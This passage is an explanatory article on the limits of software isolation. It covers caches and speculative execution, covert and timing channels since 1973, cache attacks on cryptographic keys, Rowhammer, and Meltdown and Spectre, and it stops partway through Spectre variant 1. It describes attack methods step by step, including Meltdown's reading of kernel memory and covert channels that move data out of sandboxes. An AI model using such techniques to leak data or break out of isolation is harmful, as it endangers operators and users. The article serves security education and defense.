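# Spectre, Meltdown and the limits of software isolation for untrusted code

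## What software isolation promises, and how processors run code ahead of time

Software isolation prevents a program from reading or changing data that belongs to someone else on the same machine. Web browsers depend on it whenever a page loads a script, as do cloud companies when they rent one server to several customers. The confined program is *untrusted code*, meaning that nobody relies on its author, human or AI, to behave well. An *isolation boundary* separates two parties on one machine that must not read or change each other's data.

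Engineers have long set boundaries between programs with rules about which instructions may read and write which memory. In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that read secrets across these boundaries on processors that worked as their manuals described. Both attacks exploit hardware that the separated programs still share.

### The boundaries and who enforces them

The usual boundaries differ mainly in how much the two parties have in common. The table starts with the one that shares the most.

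| Boundary | What the parties still share | Who enforces it | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate or other language sandbox | Process, kernel, processor | Compiler and language runtime | Type checks and bounds checks |
| Process | Kernel, processor | Operating system kernel | Page tables |
| Container | Kernel, processor | Operating system kernel | Page tables, namespaces, control groups |
| User-space kernel | Part of the host kernel, processor | The user-space kernel, with the host kernel behind it | Interception of system calls, page tables |
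| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, processor | Hypervisor | A second layer of page tables |
| Separate machine | Network | Whoever assigns the machines | Separate hardware |

A language sandbox puts both parties in one process, and only the language keeps them apart. The developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, call such a sandbox an *isolate*. A type check stops a program from using a number as a memory address, and a bounds check compares an array index with the array's length before a read. WebAssembly, a compact program format for browsers and servers, gives each module its own block of memory. According to WebAssembly's *Security* page, the runtime halts a module that tries to access memory outside its block and checks the type of every function the module calls indirectly.

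Confining ordinary machine code in this way is harder. Lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, list some of the obstacles: a program computes many of its jump targets and memory addresses only as it runs, and the instructions of x86 chips (those of Intel and AMD) vary in length, so a checker that scans the code beforehand may not recognise a forbidden operation. A memory-safe language, however, can in principle isolate code about as well as an operating system does, as Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, Google engineers who worked on V8, note in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019). Some researchers have tried to build operating systems that rely on such languages and run every process in one address space.

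A *process* is a running program with its own address space. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, keeps a *page table* for each process. The processor consults this table on every memory access to translate the program's address into a physical location and to check whether the program may read or write there. If a program tries to access a forbidden page, the processor raises an exception, and the kernel usually terminates the program. Only the kernel may edit the page tables. A program that needs a file or a network connection must request it from the kernel through a *system call*.

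A *container* is a group of processes with a private view of the machine. In Linux, namespaces give the container its own process numbers, user accounts and network, and control groups cap its use of processor time, memory and input/output (*The Computer System Trail*, 2026). All the containers on a host send their system calls to the same kernel, so a bug in that kernel can expose all of them. The documentation for Google's gVisor sandbox describes a workload in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise".

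gVisor itself is a *user-space kernel*: it does a kernel's work for the untrusted program while running as an ordinary program on the host. Its main component, the Sentry, intercepts system calls and handles them in its own code, a reimplementation of Linux in the memory-safe language Go. If a confined program requests its process number, the Sentry looks the number up in a private table and the host kernel never receives the call. For requests that do need the host, the Sentry makes calls of its own from a restricted list. An attacker who wants to break out therefore has to exploit two kernels that have no code in common. The separation is less complete for data. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files that the host supplies.

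A *virtual machine* runs a complete operating system, the guest, on a physical machine, the host. The *hypervisor*, the software that manages the guests, adds a second layer of page tables. The guest's kernel controls the first layer, which maps addresses to what the guest treats as physical memory. The second layer, which the guest cannot edit, translates those addresses into real physical ones. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes hardware virtualization as the de facto standard for clouds with many tenants, although full virtual machines need too much memory and start too slowly for very short jobs. Amazon's Firecracker addresses that problem with *microVMs*, virtual machines stripped down to start in a fraction of a second.

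Each step from the language sandbox to the virtual machine reduces the software that the parties share, but they still share a processor unless they run on separate machines. Sharing a processor makes possible a *side channel*, a way to learn a secret from a measurable by-product of computing, such as how long a memory read takes. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that hardware side channels may be open to any code on a system, "native, sandboxed, or virtualized", and gVisor relies on the host kernel and the hardware to defend against them.

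### Caches, guesses and shared cores

A processor works in clock cycles, around three billion a second in a typical laptop or server. Main memory is much slower. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) put the wait for a value at up to several hundred cycles in *Spectre Attacks*, the paper that introduced Spectre. *Caches*, which are small, fast memories, shorten the wait by holding copies of recently read data in blocks called *lines*, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. If the line a program needs is in the nearest cache, the read takes a few cycles. Otherwise the processor tries the next cache, which is larger and slower, and finally main memory, and it keeps a copy of the line for later. Each new line pushes out, or *evicts*, an older one. Modern Intel chips typically have three levels of cache. A chip contains several cores, each able to run its own program. Each core has its own first and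 second levels of cache, and all the cores share the third.

The processor fills the remaining waiting time with other work. In *out-of-order execution*, it starts an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. Finished instructions then *retire* in the program's original order, which is when the processor commits their results to the program's state.

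A processor often cannot yet determine which instructions come next, because the program branches on a value that has not arrived from memory. In *speculative execution*, it saves a checkpoint of its registers (the small slots that hold the values in current use), guesses the outcome, and continues along the guessed path. If the guess is correct, the processor has avoided the wait; otherwise, it restores the checkpoint and discards the work. Instructions whose results are discarded in this way are called *transient instructions*. The processor can run many instructions ahead before it discards them. In a demonstration on an Intel laptop chip, Kocher and colleagues could insert up to 188 simple instructions between a mispredicted branch and a transient read, and the read still took place.

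A bounds check in a language sandbox compiles to a comparison and a conditional branch, so the processor predicts the result of the safety check as it would for any other branch.

Processors guess about more than branches. Intel's *Hardware Features and Behavior Related to Speculative Execution* (2026) describes data speculation, in which the processor passes a value from memory to later instructions before it knows the addresses of all the intervening writes. A processor may also proceed as if an instruction will not cause an exception.

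The *branch predictor* makes the guesses about where a program goes next. Branches account for roughly 15 to 30 percent of executed instructions, according to Chen, Qu and Zhang (2024), in *Dissecting Conditional Branch Predictors of Apple Firestorm and Qualcomm Oryon*, so its accuracy matters a great deal for speed. It has several parts:

- The *direction predictor* guesses whether a conditional branch will jump or carry on to the next instruction.
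- The *branch target buffer* stores the addresses of recent branches together with the places they jumped to. Many processors add a separate predictor for indirect branches, which take their destination from a register or from memory and may go to many different places.
- The *return stack* records the address that follows each function call, so that the processor can predict where the function will return.
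- The *branch history* is a compact record of the branches that the program has just taken. It lets the predictor make different guesses for the same branch, depending on how the program got there.

In a common design, the history sits in one long register. At each taken branch, the processor shifts the register by a fixed number of bits and mixes in a short digest of the branch's address and its destination, and the oldest entries drop off the end. Manufacturers publish few details, so Chen and colleagues measured the length of this history on cores from Apple and Qualcomm. They made one branch depend on an earlier random one and placed more and more unrelated jumps between the two. The predictor made no errors at 100 taken branches, but at 101 it was wrong half the time, no better than chance.

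The predictor's tables are small, and the processor may use only part of a branch's address to find an entry. Kocher and colleagues found in their tests that 20 bits of the address were enough for the branch target buffer. Two branches in different programs can therefore share an entry, and one program's past behaviour then affects the processor's guesses for the other.

*Simultaneous multithreading* (SMT), which Intel calls hyper-threading, runs two programs on one core at the same time, so that one can use circuits the other leaves idle. Both share the core's caches and predictors. Without SMT, programs take turns on a core, and each starts with whatever the previous one left in the caches and predictors. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) concluded in *No Security Without Time Protection* that an operating system cannot prevent timing leaks between hyper-threads without new hardware support,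 and that both threads of a core should always belong to the same party.

### What the processor's manual covers

A processor's manual defines its *instruction set architecture*, which specifies the registers and memory and how each instruction changes them. The contents of those registers and memory are the *architectural state*. *Microarchitectural state* is the contents of the caches, buffers and predictors inside the chip. It affects how fast a program runs but not the result the architecture specifies.

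Mcilroy and colleagues model the relation between architectural and microarchitectural state as a function R, which maps each observable microarchitectural state to an architectural one. Many microarchitectural states map to the same architectural state. For example, the registers and memory hold the same values whether or not a particular line is in the cache. A chip is correct if, for every run that the manual prescribes, the chip's own run ends in a microarchitectural state that R maps to the right architectural state. Any of the matching microarchitectural states will do, and the run can take any number of cycles. However, a program with a clock can tell a fast microarchitectural state from a slow one. Mcilroy and colleagues therefore regard timing channels as a consequence of optimisation in general, not as bugs in particular chips.

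Every software boundary in the table is a set of rules about architectural state. Bounds checks restrict which values a program can load into a register, and page tables restrict which addresses it can read. After a wrong guess, the processor undoes the changes to registers and memory, so the rules have held by the manual's standard. But it does not undo everything. Intel's *Introduction to Speculative Execution Side Channel Methods* (2018) states that speculative operations can modify caches and predictors without changing architectural state.

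The manual gives software very little control over this hidden state. Ge and colleagues tested how well an operating system could clear it with documented instructions on three Intel processors and one Arm processor. They had one program leave traces in caches and branch predictors, applied every reset in the manuals, and measured whether a second program could still detect the traces. On all four processors, it could do so through at least one channel. The only x86 instruction for clearing the caches emptied every level at once and took up to 12 milliseconds, too long to repeat each time the machine switches between programs. After Spectre, Intel issued a microcode update (new firmware for the processor) that closed the remaining channels on the Intel chips that supported it, but only when combined with the slow cache flush.

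Manufacturers have since made a few promises about timing, chiefly for cryptographic software. *Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) reviews the schemes that Arm introduced in 2020, RISC-V (an open instruction set) in 2021 and Intel in 2022. Under Intel's scheme, a program can switch on a mode in which the time taken by listed instructions does not depend on the data they process. Before these schemes, programmers had no such guarantee for future chips. The promises are narrow. An instruction's timing may still depend on the address it uses, and Arm has repeatedly removed instructions from its list. RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024) excludes loads, stores and conditional branches, the operations that involve caches and branch predictors. Cryptographers can work within these limits by keeping secrets out of addresses and branch conditions, but a sandbox operator cannot, because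 whoever writes the untrusted code decides what it reads and where it branches.

A fuller remedy would be a *leakage contract*, an addition to the instruction set that specifies which events may influence timing. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that a small processor design with speculation satisfies such a contract. Their design has a minimal instruction set and runs a single hardware thread, so it is far simpler than a commercial server chip.

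### Reading a byte from the cache

A program can read hidden state using only a clock, as a short example shows. The secret is one byte, a number from 0 to 255. The observer has an array that fills 256 cache lines, one for each possible value, which takes 16 kilobytes if lines are 64 bytes long. In this example, a read takes about 40 cycles from the cache and about 300 from main memory, though these latencies are only illustrative.

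1. The observer removes all 256 lines from the cache.
2. Code with access to the secret reads the line whose number equals the secret byte. If the byte is 83, the standard code for the letter S, it reads line 83, and the processor places a copy of that line in the cache.
3. The observer reads every line in turn and times each read.

| Line | Time in cycles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 304 |
| 1 | 297 |
| … | about 300 |
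| 82 | 301 |
| **83** | **41** |
| 84 | 299 |
| … | about 300 |
| 255 | 302 |

Only line 83 is fast, so the byte is 83. The observer has read only its own array, which page tables and bounds checks allow. The timed reads take about 76,500 cycles in total, or about 26 microseconds at three billion cycles a second, and reveal all eight bits of the byte. Each timed read also brings its line into the cache, so the observer has to clear the array from the cache again before measuring the next byte. On a busy machine, another program may evict the fast line before the observer times it, so the observer usually repeats the measurement and keeps the most frequent answer.

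The result is the same if the read in step 2 is transient. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios, 2025) describes how the processor discards the values it loaded, but the line stays in the cache, and the shortest of the 256 times still reveals the byte. If the read is ordinary, the code that holds the secret has to perform it, either as part of its normal work or deliberately to send a message. In the deliberate case, the cache is a *covert channel*. Mcilroy and colleagues note that before Spectre, timing attacks had only observed computations that a program legitimately carried out, and engineers mostly considered them a problem for encryption software.

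## 1973 to 2017: leaks through shared hardware before Spectre

Leaks through shared hardware were an old problem by the time of Spectre. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program someone else wrote. Access rules can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they do not stop it from passing this data to the program's author. Lampson named this the *confinement problem* and noted that the customer would usually see no sign of a leak.

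### From confinement to bandwidth limits

In Lampson's examples, a program can leak data by writing a file in its author's directory or by encoding a few bits in the bill for its services. It can open and close a file in a pattern while the author's program tries to open the same file and records when the system refuses. A program can also vary how much it computes or how often it fetches memory pages from disk, and another program can observe the effect on the machine's speed. Lampson introduced the term *covert channel* for this last kind of leak. Noise does not close such a channel, because a suitable code can still carry the message, though slowly.

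In Lampson's solution, the customer specifies in advance everything that the program may feed into a covert channel, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk accesses. He expected the overhead to be high, and suggested limiting the rate of leakage as a lower-overhead alternative for customers who could tolerate some. Steven Lipner examined the overhead in 1975 and, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

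Some engineers thought such leaks were too slow to matter. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics operating system, recounts on the Multicians website that he said so to a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes on a Multics machine at MIT under average load. Text typed into one appeared in the other's output a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a lost letter. The sender brought certain pages of a public file into memory by reading them, and the receiver timed its own reads of the same pages.

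In the 1980s the US Department of Defense gave figures for acceptable covert-channel rates in its criteria for secure computer systems, known as the "Orange Book". The book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings, because removing them could cost too much, and recommends that a system be able to log the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. These limits protect documents better than encryption keys, since a program sending one bit per second needs about three months to send a megabyte but only about two minutes to send a 128-bit key.

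Digital Equipment Corporation tried to control faster channels in its VAX security kernel, a hypervisor designed for the highest Orange Book rating. One of these channels used the bus that connects the processors to memory. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes a sender that, in each millisecond, either floods the bus with requests to send a 1 or makes no requests to send a 0. The receiver makes requests at a constant rate and measures whether they slow down, so the channel carries 1,000 bits per second.

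Hu, an engineer at Digital, targeted the receiver's clock with *fuzzy time*, which makes every clock that a program can consult noisy. The kernel holds back interrupts and incoming data and delivers them at random intervals, 20 milliseconds apart on average. Hu reported that fuzzy time reduced the bus channel to under ten bits per second and used 5 to 6 percent of processor time. Gray objected that the channel rate came from a sender and receiver that Digital's team had written and timed. Such a test proves that the channel can carry at least the measured rate, but a cleverer attacker might do better. Trostle (1993) modelled a system with fuzzy time and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

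After Digital cancelled the kernel, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) applied the idea to a hypervisor on x86 chips in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*. Programs on these chips can ordinarily read a counter of clock cycles. Blocking access to that counter is not enough on a machine with several processors, because a program can build its own clock from a second thread that only counts.

### Reading keys from time and caches

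The designers of these systems worried about malicious software that sends data on purpose. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that ordinary encryption software can leak its key by accident. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptographic methods, raise a number *y* to a secret power *x* and keep the remainder after division by *n*. The simplest program goes through *x* one bit at a time, squaring a running result at every bit and also multiplying it by *y* when the bit is 1. The time each step takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

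An attacker who knows *y* and the total time for many such operations can recover *x* bit by bit. The attacker guesses the next bit, calculates how long the steps up to that point should have taken for each *y*, and subtracts this from each total. Suppose that *x* has *w* bits, that each bit's step contributes a variance of Var(*t*), and that measurement error contributes Var(*e*). If the first *b* bits are all correct, the remaining times have variance

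Var(*e*) + (*w* − *b*) · Var(*t*).

If the last of those bits is wrong, the subtraction adds variation instead of removing it, and the variance is larger by 2 · Var(*t*) than with a correct guess. The attacker keeps the guess with the smaller variance. Kocher tried this on a cryptographic toolkit running on a 120 MHz Pentium. With 250 timings, the correct guess had the smaller variance in 88.5 percent of trials. A wrong guess also makes all later predictions wrong, so the attacker soon notices and can go back to correct it.

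Random delays are a weak defence, since the attacker can average them out over more timings. Kocher's better defence was *blinding*, in which the software multiplies the input by a secret random number and removes its effect from the result, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers the processor is working on. Kocher also expected cache hits to cause problems for ciphers that look values up in tables.

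Fast software versions of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, read memory at addresses that depend on the key. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005), in *Cache attacks and countermeasures*, used the cache to recover AES keys. Their most effective method, *Prime+Probe*, works even if the attacker and the victim share no memory. Each memory address can be cached only in one small group of lines, called a *set*. The attacker fills the sets with its own data, lets the victim encrypt something, and then times how long it takes to read the data again. A slow read means the victim used that set and pushed out the attacker's data.

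In the first round of AES, the software looks up table entry *p* ⊕ *k*, where *p* is a byte of the message, *k* is a byte of the key, and ⊕ compares the two bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. Anyone who knows *p* and the entry number can therefore work out *k*. The cache reveals only which line holds the entry. With 4-byte entries and 64-byte lines, each line holds 16 entries, so the attacker learns four of the key byte's eight bits and gets the other four from later rounds. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009), in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, recovered the full key of an encrypted Linux disk after 800 writes to it, with 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis. Page tables protect the data in the cache but don't hide the pattern in which a program accesses it.

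Also in 2005, Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* described an attack on RSA on a Pentium 4 with hyper-threading. His spy program ran on one thread of a core and repeatedly timed its access to the first-level cache, while OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, used a 1024-bit key on the other thread. Squaring and multiplication left different traces in the cache. Their order revealed about 200 of the 512 bits in each of the two secret exponents, and the traces of stored multipliers revealed about 110 more, enough to factor the key easily. When Percival used the same cache as a covert channel, it carried 400 kilobytes per second, 32,000 times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate.

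Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, doubted that anyone would manage a "real-world attack" with Percival's method, according to Netcraft's *Researcher attack could expose SSL certs on shared servers*. Intel told eWeek that it was working with operating system vendors on safeguards. Koch (2005), the lead developer of the encryption program GnuPG, argued in the mailing-list post *AES sidechannel attack by Osvik/Shamir/Tromer* that nobody should keep private keys on a multi-user machine anyway, since its administrator could take them.

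That advice became hard to follow as companies moved to rented servers. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) points out that an attacker no longer had to break into the victim's machine or get an account on it, but could buy time on it from the provider. The attacker still had to land on the right machine. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues tested this on Amazon's EC2 service in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). They rented virtual machines of every type in every US zone and found that Amazon's internal network addresses revealed where and how a machine was running. Using these addresses as a map, an attacker could spend a few dollars on virtual machines and, in some scenarios, have a 40 percent chance of sharing a server with a chosen target.

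Their attacks after landing there were more modest. On EC2, they detected the load on a neighbour's web server and sent messages between two of their own virtual machines at about 0.2 bits per second. On a similar machine in their laboratory, they timed a neighbour's keystrokes to within about 13 milliseconds and missed 5 percent of them. They did not extract a key, partly because Amazon's hypervisor moved virtual machines between cores. Still, they saw no complete defence except letting customers pay for dedicated servers.

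Other researchers did extract a key from a neighbouring virtual machine a few years later, but the spy and victim had to take turns on one core. *FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) removed that requirement. Hypervisors often save memory by keeping a single copy of pages that are identical in several guests. Intel's chips let any program flush a line of such a page from every cache in the processor, including the shared third level. The spy flushes a line of the victim's program code, waits briefly, and times a read of it. A fast read means the victim has just run that code. Yarom and Falkner watched GnuPG's squaring and multiplication code from another virtual machine and recovered, on average, 96.7 percent of the secret key bits from a single signature. Combining two signatures gave them the whole key. They used idle laboratory machines and expected other programs on a busy server to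 add noise.

In *The Spy in the Sandbox* a year later, Yossef Oren and colleagues at Columbia University carried out a cache attack from a web page. JavaScript has no instruction to flush a cache line, so their script used a form of Prime+Probe, filling the third-level cache with an ordinary array and timing reads of it with the browser's clock. The pattern of cache activity revealed which of eight popular websites a user had open elsewhere, with an accuracy of more than 80 percent. The user only had to visit the attacker's page. Browser makers responded by making the clock coarser.

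### The promise of constant-time code

All these attacks on keys depended on the victim doing something differently for different secrets. Cryptographers therefore adopted *constant-time programming*, the rule that a secret must never affect which way a branch goes, which memory address the program accesses or how long an individual instruction takes. Percival wrote that if software followed this rule, "all timing side channels are immediately and trivially closed". He estimated that it might slow RSA by as little as 10 percent. But it required a lot of rewriting, because OpenSSL's code for arithmetic on large numbers alone contained over a thousand "if" statements.

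Partial versions of the rule gave incomplete protection. After Flush+Reload, GnuPG's developers changed the program to multiply at every bit and discard the result when the bit was 0. This hid the difference that Yarom and Falkner had measured, but they warned that the new code still accessed data in a pattern that depended on the key. OpenSSL had gone further by arranging its tables so that every lookup touched the same cache lines. In 2016 Yarom, Genkin and Heninger, in *CacheBleed*, still recovered its RSA keys after observing 16,000 operations. Some Intel chips divide each cache line into banks and delay one of two simultaneous accesses to the same bank, so timing revealed the position of an access within a line. Code that never used secrets to choose addresses would not have had this weakness.

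By 2017, it was reasonable to believe that a program could leak only what it accessed during correct execution, and that careful constant-time code was safe. Constant-time programming was impractical for most other software, as Yarom and Falkner acknowledged, but that software was also a less attractive target than an encryption key.

In Yarom and Falkner's traces, the processor sometimes fetched squaring code before it had determined the value of the key bit that would decide whether that code ran next. They correctly identified this as speculative execution and treated it as noise for the attacker to filter out. They even expected it to help protect GnuPG, because whatever the bit's value, the processor would probably fetch the one small section of code that still depended on the key.

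### Messages between virtual machines

Constant-time code does not stop a program from deliberately leaking a secret, which was Lampson's original concern. Ristenpart and colleagues did not consider covert channels a major threat in the cloud of 2009, since two cooperating virtual machines could usually communicate over the network. Covert channels become important when an operator cuts off network access to stop untrusted code from sending data out. To get data out, the code then needs only a cooperating program that has network access and runs on the same physical machine.

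Such channels were fast in laboratory conditions. *Understanding Contention-Based Channels* reports more than 500 kilobits per second between virtual machines on the same hardware. It was less clear whether the channels could work reliably on a busy server, where other programs disturb the cache and the hypervisor may suspend the sender or the receiver at any moment. A suspended receiver misses an unknown number of bits. Ordinary error-correcting codes cannot repair this, because they only work if the bits that do arrive are in the right positions.

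Clémentine Maurice and colleagues solved the problem in *Hello from the Other Side* (2017) with methods from wireless networking. Their sender divides the message into numbered packets, and the receiver requests any that go missing. Once the packets are in order, an error-correcting code repairs the remaining wrong bits. On EC2 the channel carried more than 45 kilobytes per second without errors, nearly two million times the rate that Ristenpart and colleagues had measured there eight years earlier. It was reliable enough for an SSH session (an encrypted remote login) between two virtual machines with no network between them. To prevent this, a sandbox operator has to run programs that might collude on separate hardware or stop the hardware from sharing resources between them.

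### Rowhammer: changing memory without writing to it

Unlike the attacks described so far, which only read or send data, *Rowhammer* changes it. A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The program doesn't need permission to read or write that nearby row.

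Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described the effect in 2014, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. As few as 139,000 activations of a row caused a flip. The program has to flush its data from the cache between reads, because otherwise the reads would be served from the cache and would not activate the row. Unlike a timing leak, a flipped bit is a hardware fault that changes the stored data. Manufacturers had packed memory cells closer together with each generation, which made the disturbance worse.

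In March 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google showed that the fault could defeat two isolation boundaries. The first was Native Client, a sandbox in Chrome that inspected machine code before running it. They flipped bits in code that had already passed inspection, which turned safe instructions into forbidden ones. The second was the Linux kernel. Their program made the kernel fill much of memory with page tables, then hammered memory until a bit flip changed the physical address in one entry. If that entry then pointed to one of the program's own page tables, the program could edit its own permissions and gain access to all of the machine's memory. Bits flipped in about half of the 29 laptops they tested.

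Google removed the cache-flush instruction from Native Client, but other researchers soon caused bit flips from JavaScript by using ordinary reads to push data out of the cache. In *Flip Feng Shui* (2016), Kaveh Razavi and colleagues attacked a neighbouring virtual machine. They used the same page merging as Flush+Reload to get the victim's public key into a vulnerable spot in memory, then flipped a bit to turn it into a key they could break.

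Memory makers responded in the next generation, DDR4, with circuits designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a few rows at a time. *TRRespass* (2020) got past them on some modules by hammering many rows at once. *Blacksmith* (2021) varied how often it hammered each row and got past them on every module tested. DDR5 added further protection and at first seemed much harder to attack. *ZenHammer* (2024) found bit flips on only one DDR5 module. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published *Phoenix*, which follows the refresh cycle of SK Hynix DDR5 modules over long periods and hammers when the protection is not monitoring row accesses.

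| Attack | Memory | Modules with flips |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | DDR3 | 110 of 129 |
| *TRRespass*, 2020 | DDR4 | 13 of 42 |
| *Blacksmith*, 2021 | DDR4 | 40 of 40 |
| *ZenHammer*, 2024 | DDR5 | 1 of 10 |
| *Phoenix*, 2025 | DDR5, SK Hynix only | 15 of 15 |

The groups chose their modules differently, so the table does not measure how common the fault is. *Phoenix* shows that DDR5 does not guarantee protection. On a desktop computer with default settings, the attack gave an ordinary program full control in as little as 109 seconds. Refreshing memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the computer by about 8 percent. Counting every row's activations exactly is a more thorough fix. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, added such counters to the DDR5 standard in 2024, but owners cannot add them to existing modules.

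Graphics processors have the same weakness. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a card that data centres use for AI. Flipping one bit in an image-recognition model's weights cut the model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction, which repairs single flips but slows some AI work by up to 10 percent. In *GPUBreach* (2026), the Toronto group corrupted the card's page tables. This gave an unprivileged program on the card access to other programs' GPU memory and, through bugs in NVIDIA's driver, control of the host computer.

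## January 2018: how Meltdown and Spectre work

Yarom and Falkner had treated speculative execution as noise in their measurements. By 2017 several researchers had independently discovered that an attacker could use speculative execution to read other programs' memory. Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Horn made it public on 3 January 2018. *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel* (2018) describes three variants. Variant 1, *bounds check bypass*, and variant 2, *branch target injection*, are the two original forms of Spectre. Variant 3, *rogue data cache load*, is Meltdown.

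In all three attacks, transient instructions read a secret byte and use it to choose which cache line to load. The attacker then recovers the byte by timing reads, as in the earlier example with 256 lines. In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads memory that the page tables forbid it to use. In Spectre, the processor guesses wrong while running code that has permission to read the secret, and that code leaks it.

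### Meltdown: using a forbidden value before the exception

Until 2018, the major operating systems gave every process a page table that covered the kernel's memory as well as the process's own. A permission bit marked each kernel page as off limits to ordinary programs. This made system calls fast, because the processor did not have to change page tables to enter the kernel. Because the kernel has to handle every program's data, it also kept most of the machine's physical memory mapped. Linux and Apple's OS X mapped all of it, and Windows mapped a large part. Every program's page table therefore mapped nearly all of the machine's memory, and only the permission bit kept the program from reading it.

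Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, got past this bit in three steps:

1. The attacker's program reads a byte at a kernel address. The processor fetches the byte and checks the permission bit in parallel. The check fails, but the processor raises the exception only when the read retires.
2. In the meantime, out-of-order execution passes the forbidden byte to the next instructions. They use it to choose a position in an array that belongs to the attacker, and the processor loads that part of the array into the cache.
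3. The read retires and raises the exception. The processor discards the byte and everything it calculated from it, but the line stays in the cache, and the attacker finds it by timing.

The second step works only if it happens before the exception. Otherwise, the processor has already replaced the byte with a zero, and the attacker has to try again.

An exception normally ends the program, so the attacker also needs a way to keep it running. One way is to have the operating system pass the exception to a routine in the attacker's program, which all modern systems allow. Another uses TSX, a feature of some Intel chips that groups instructions into a transaction. If one instruction fails, the processor undoes the whole group without raising an exception. On an Intel desktop chip, Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at 123 kilobytes per second with the first method and 503 with TSX, and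 at most 0.03 percent of the bytes were wrong. At the higher rate, an attacker could copy 16 gigabytes in about nine hours. The 256 timed reads per byte in the earlier example would allow less than 40 kilobytes per second. Lipp and colleagues avoided most of those reads by leaking one bit at a time, which takes one timed read per bit.

Meltdown does not depend on any bug in the operating system. Lipp and colleagues used it to read saved passwords from Firefox's memory. They also read one container's memory from another on the same host, because the containers share a kernel that maps all of physical memory. Full virtual machines were better protected, because a guest's page tables do not cover the host's memory. Xen's older paravirtualised mode was an exception, because it places the hypervisor in the same address space as the guest.

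All the chips that leaked in these tests were Intel's, and the flaw affected designs going back to at least 2010. On AMD and Arm chips, Lipp and colleagues saw transient instructions run after an exception but could not extract any kernel data. They did not rule out that a faster version of the attack would succeed. Horn believed Meltdown could read only data already in the core's first-level cache, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Claudio Canella and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attack has also extracted data from main memory, though more slowly.

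### Kernel page-table isolation and new chips

A fix for Meltdown already existed. Daniel Gruss and colleagues had written a Linux patch called KAISER to stop earlier side-channel attacks from revealing the kernel's position in memory, which operating systems randomize to make kernel bugs harder to exploit. KAISER removes nearly all kernel memory from the page table that the processor uses while an ordinary program runs. The processor switches to a second, complete table when the program enters the kernel. The removed kernel addresses therefore have no translation while an attacker's program runs, so the processor cannot fetch the data stored there.

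Linux adopted the patch as *kernel page-table isolation* (KPTI), and Microsoft and Apple introduced similar changes. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that it stopped their attack on Linux. A few kilobytes of kernel memory must stay mapped because x86 processors need them to enter the kernel. This memory holds no passwords or keys, but it may contain pointers that reveal where the rest of the kernel is. KPTI also assumes that a program cannot read memory its page table does not map. Foreshadow, an attack published in August 2018, showed that this assumption is false for some data.

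KPTI slows programs down because the processor has to switch page tables more often. According to *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018), it makes an additional switch every time a program enters or leaves the kernel, and copying data between a program and the kernel also takes longer. A program that mainly calculates therefore slows down little, while one that constantly reads files or network packets slows down more because it makes many system calls.

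New chips could fix Meltdown without this drawback by acting on the permission bit, which the processor already has, before passing the value on. Lipp and colleagues thought that making every memory access wait for this check would be slow. They preferred a fixed division of the address space, with programs in the lower half and the kernel in the upper half, so that the processor could decide from the address alone whether to allow a read. Intel did not publish this kind of detail about its own fix, but its Coffee Lake R chips brought Meltdown resistance to the consumer market, according to *Fallout* (2019).

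### Variant 1: past a bounds check

KPTI and these new chips do nothing against Spectre, in which the code that reads the secret is allowed to read it. Kocher and colleagues explain variant 1 with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The first line is a bounds check on `x`. The second reads the byte at position `x` of `array1`, multiplies it by 256, and uses the result as the position to read in `array2`. Suppose `array1` has 16 entries and starts at memory address 1,000, and a secret byte in the same process is stored at address 5,000. The secret byte has the value 65, the standard code for the letter A. The attacker can choose `x`, just as any caller of a system call or library function chooses its inputs.

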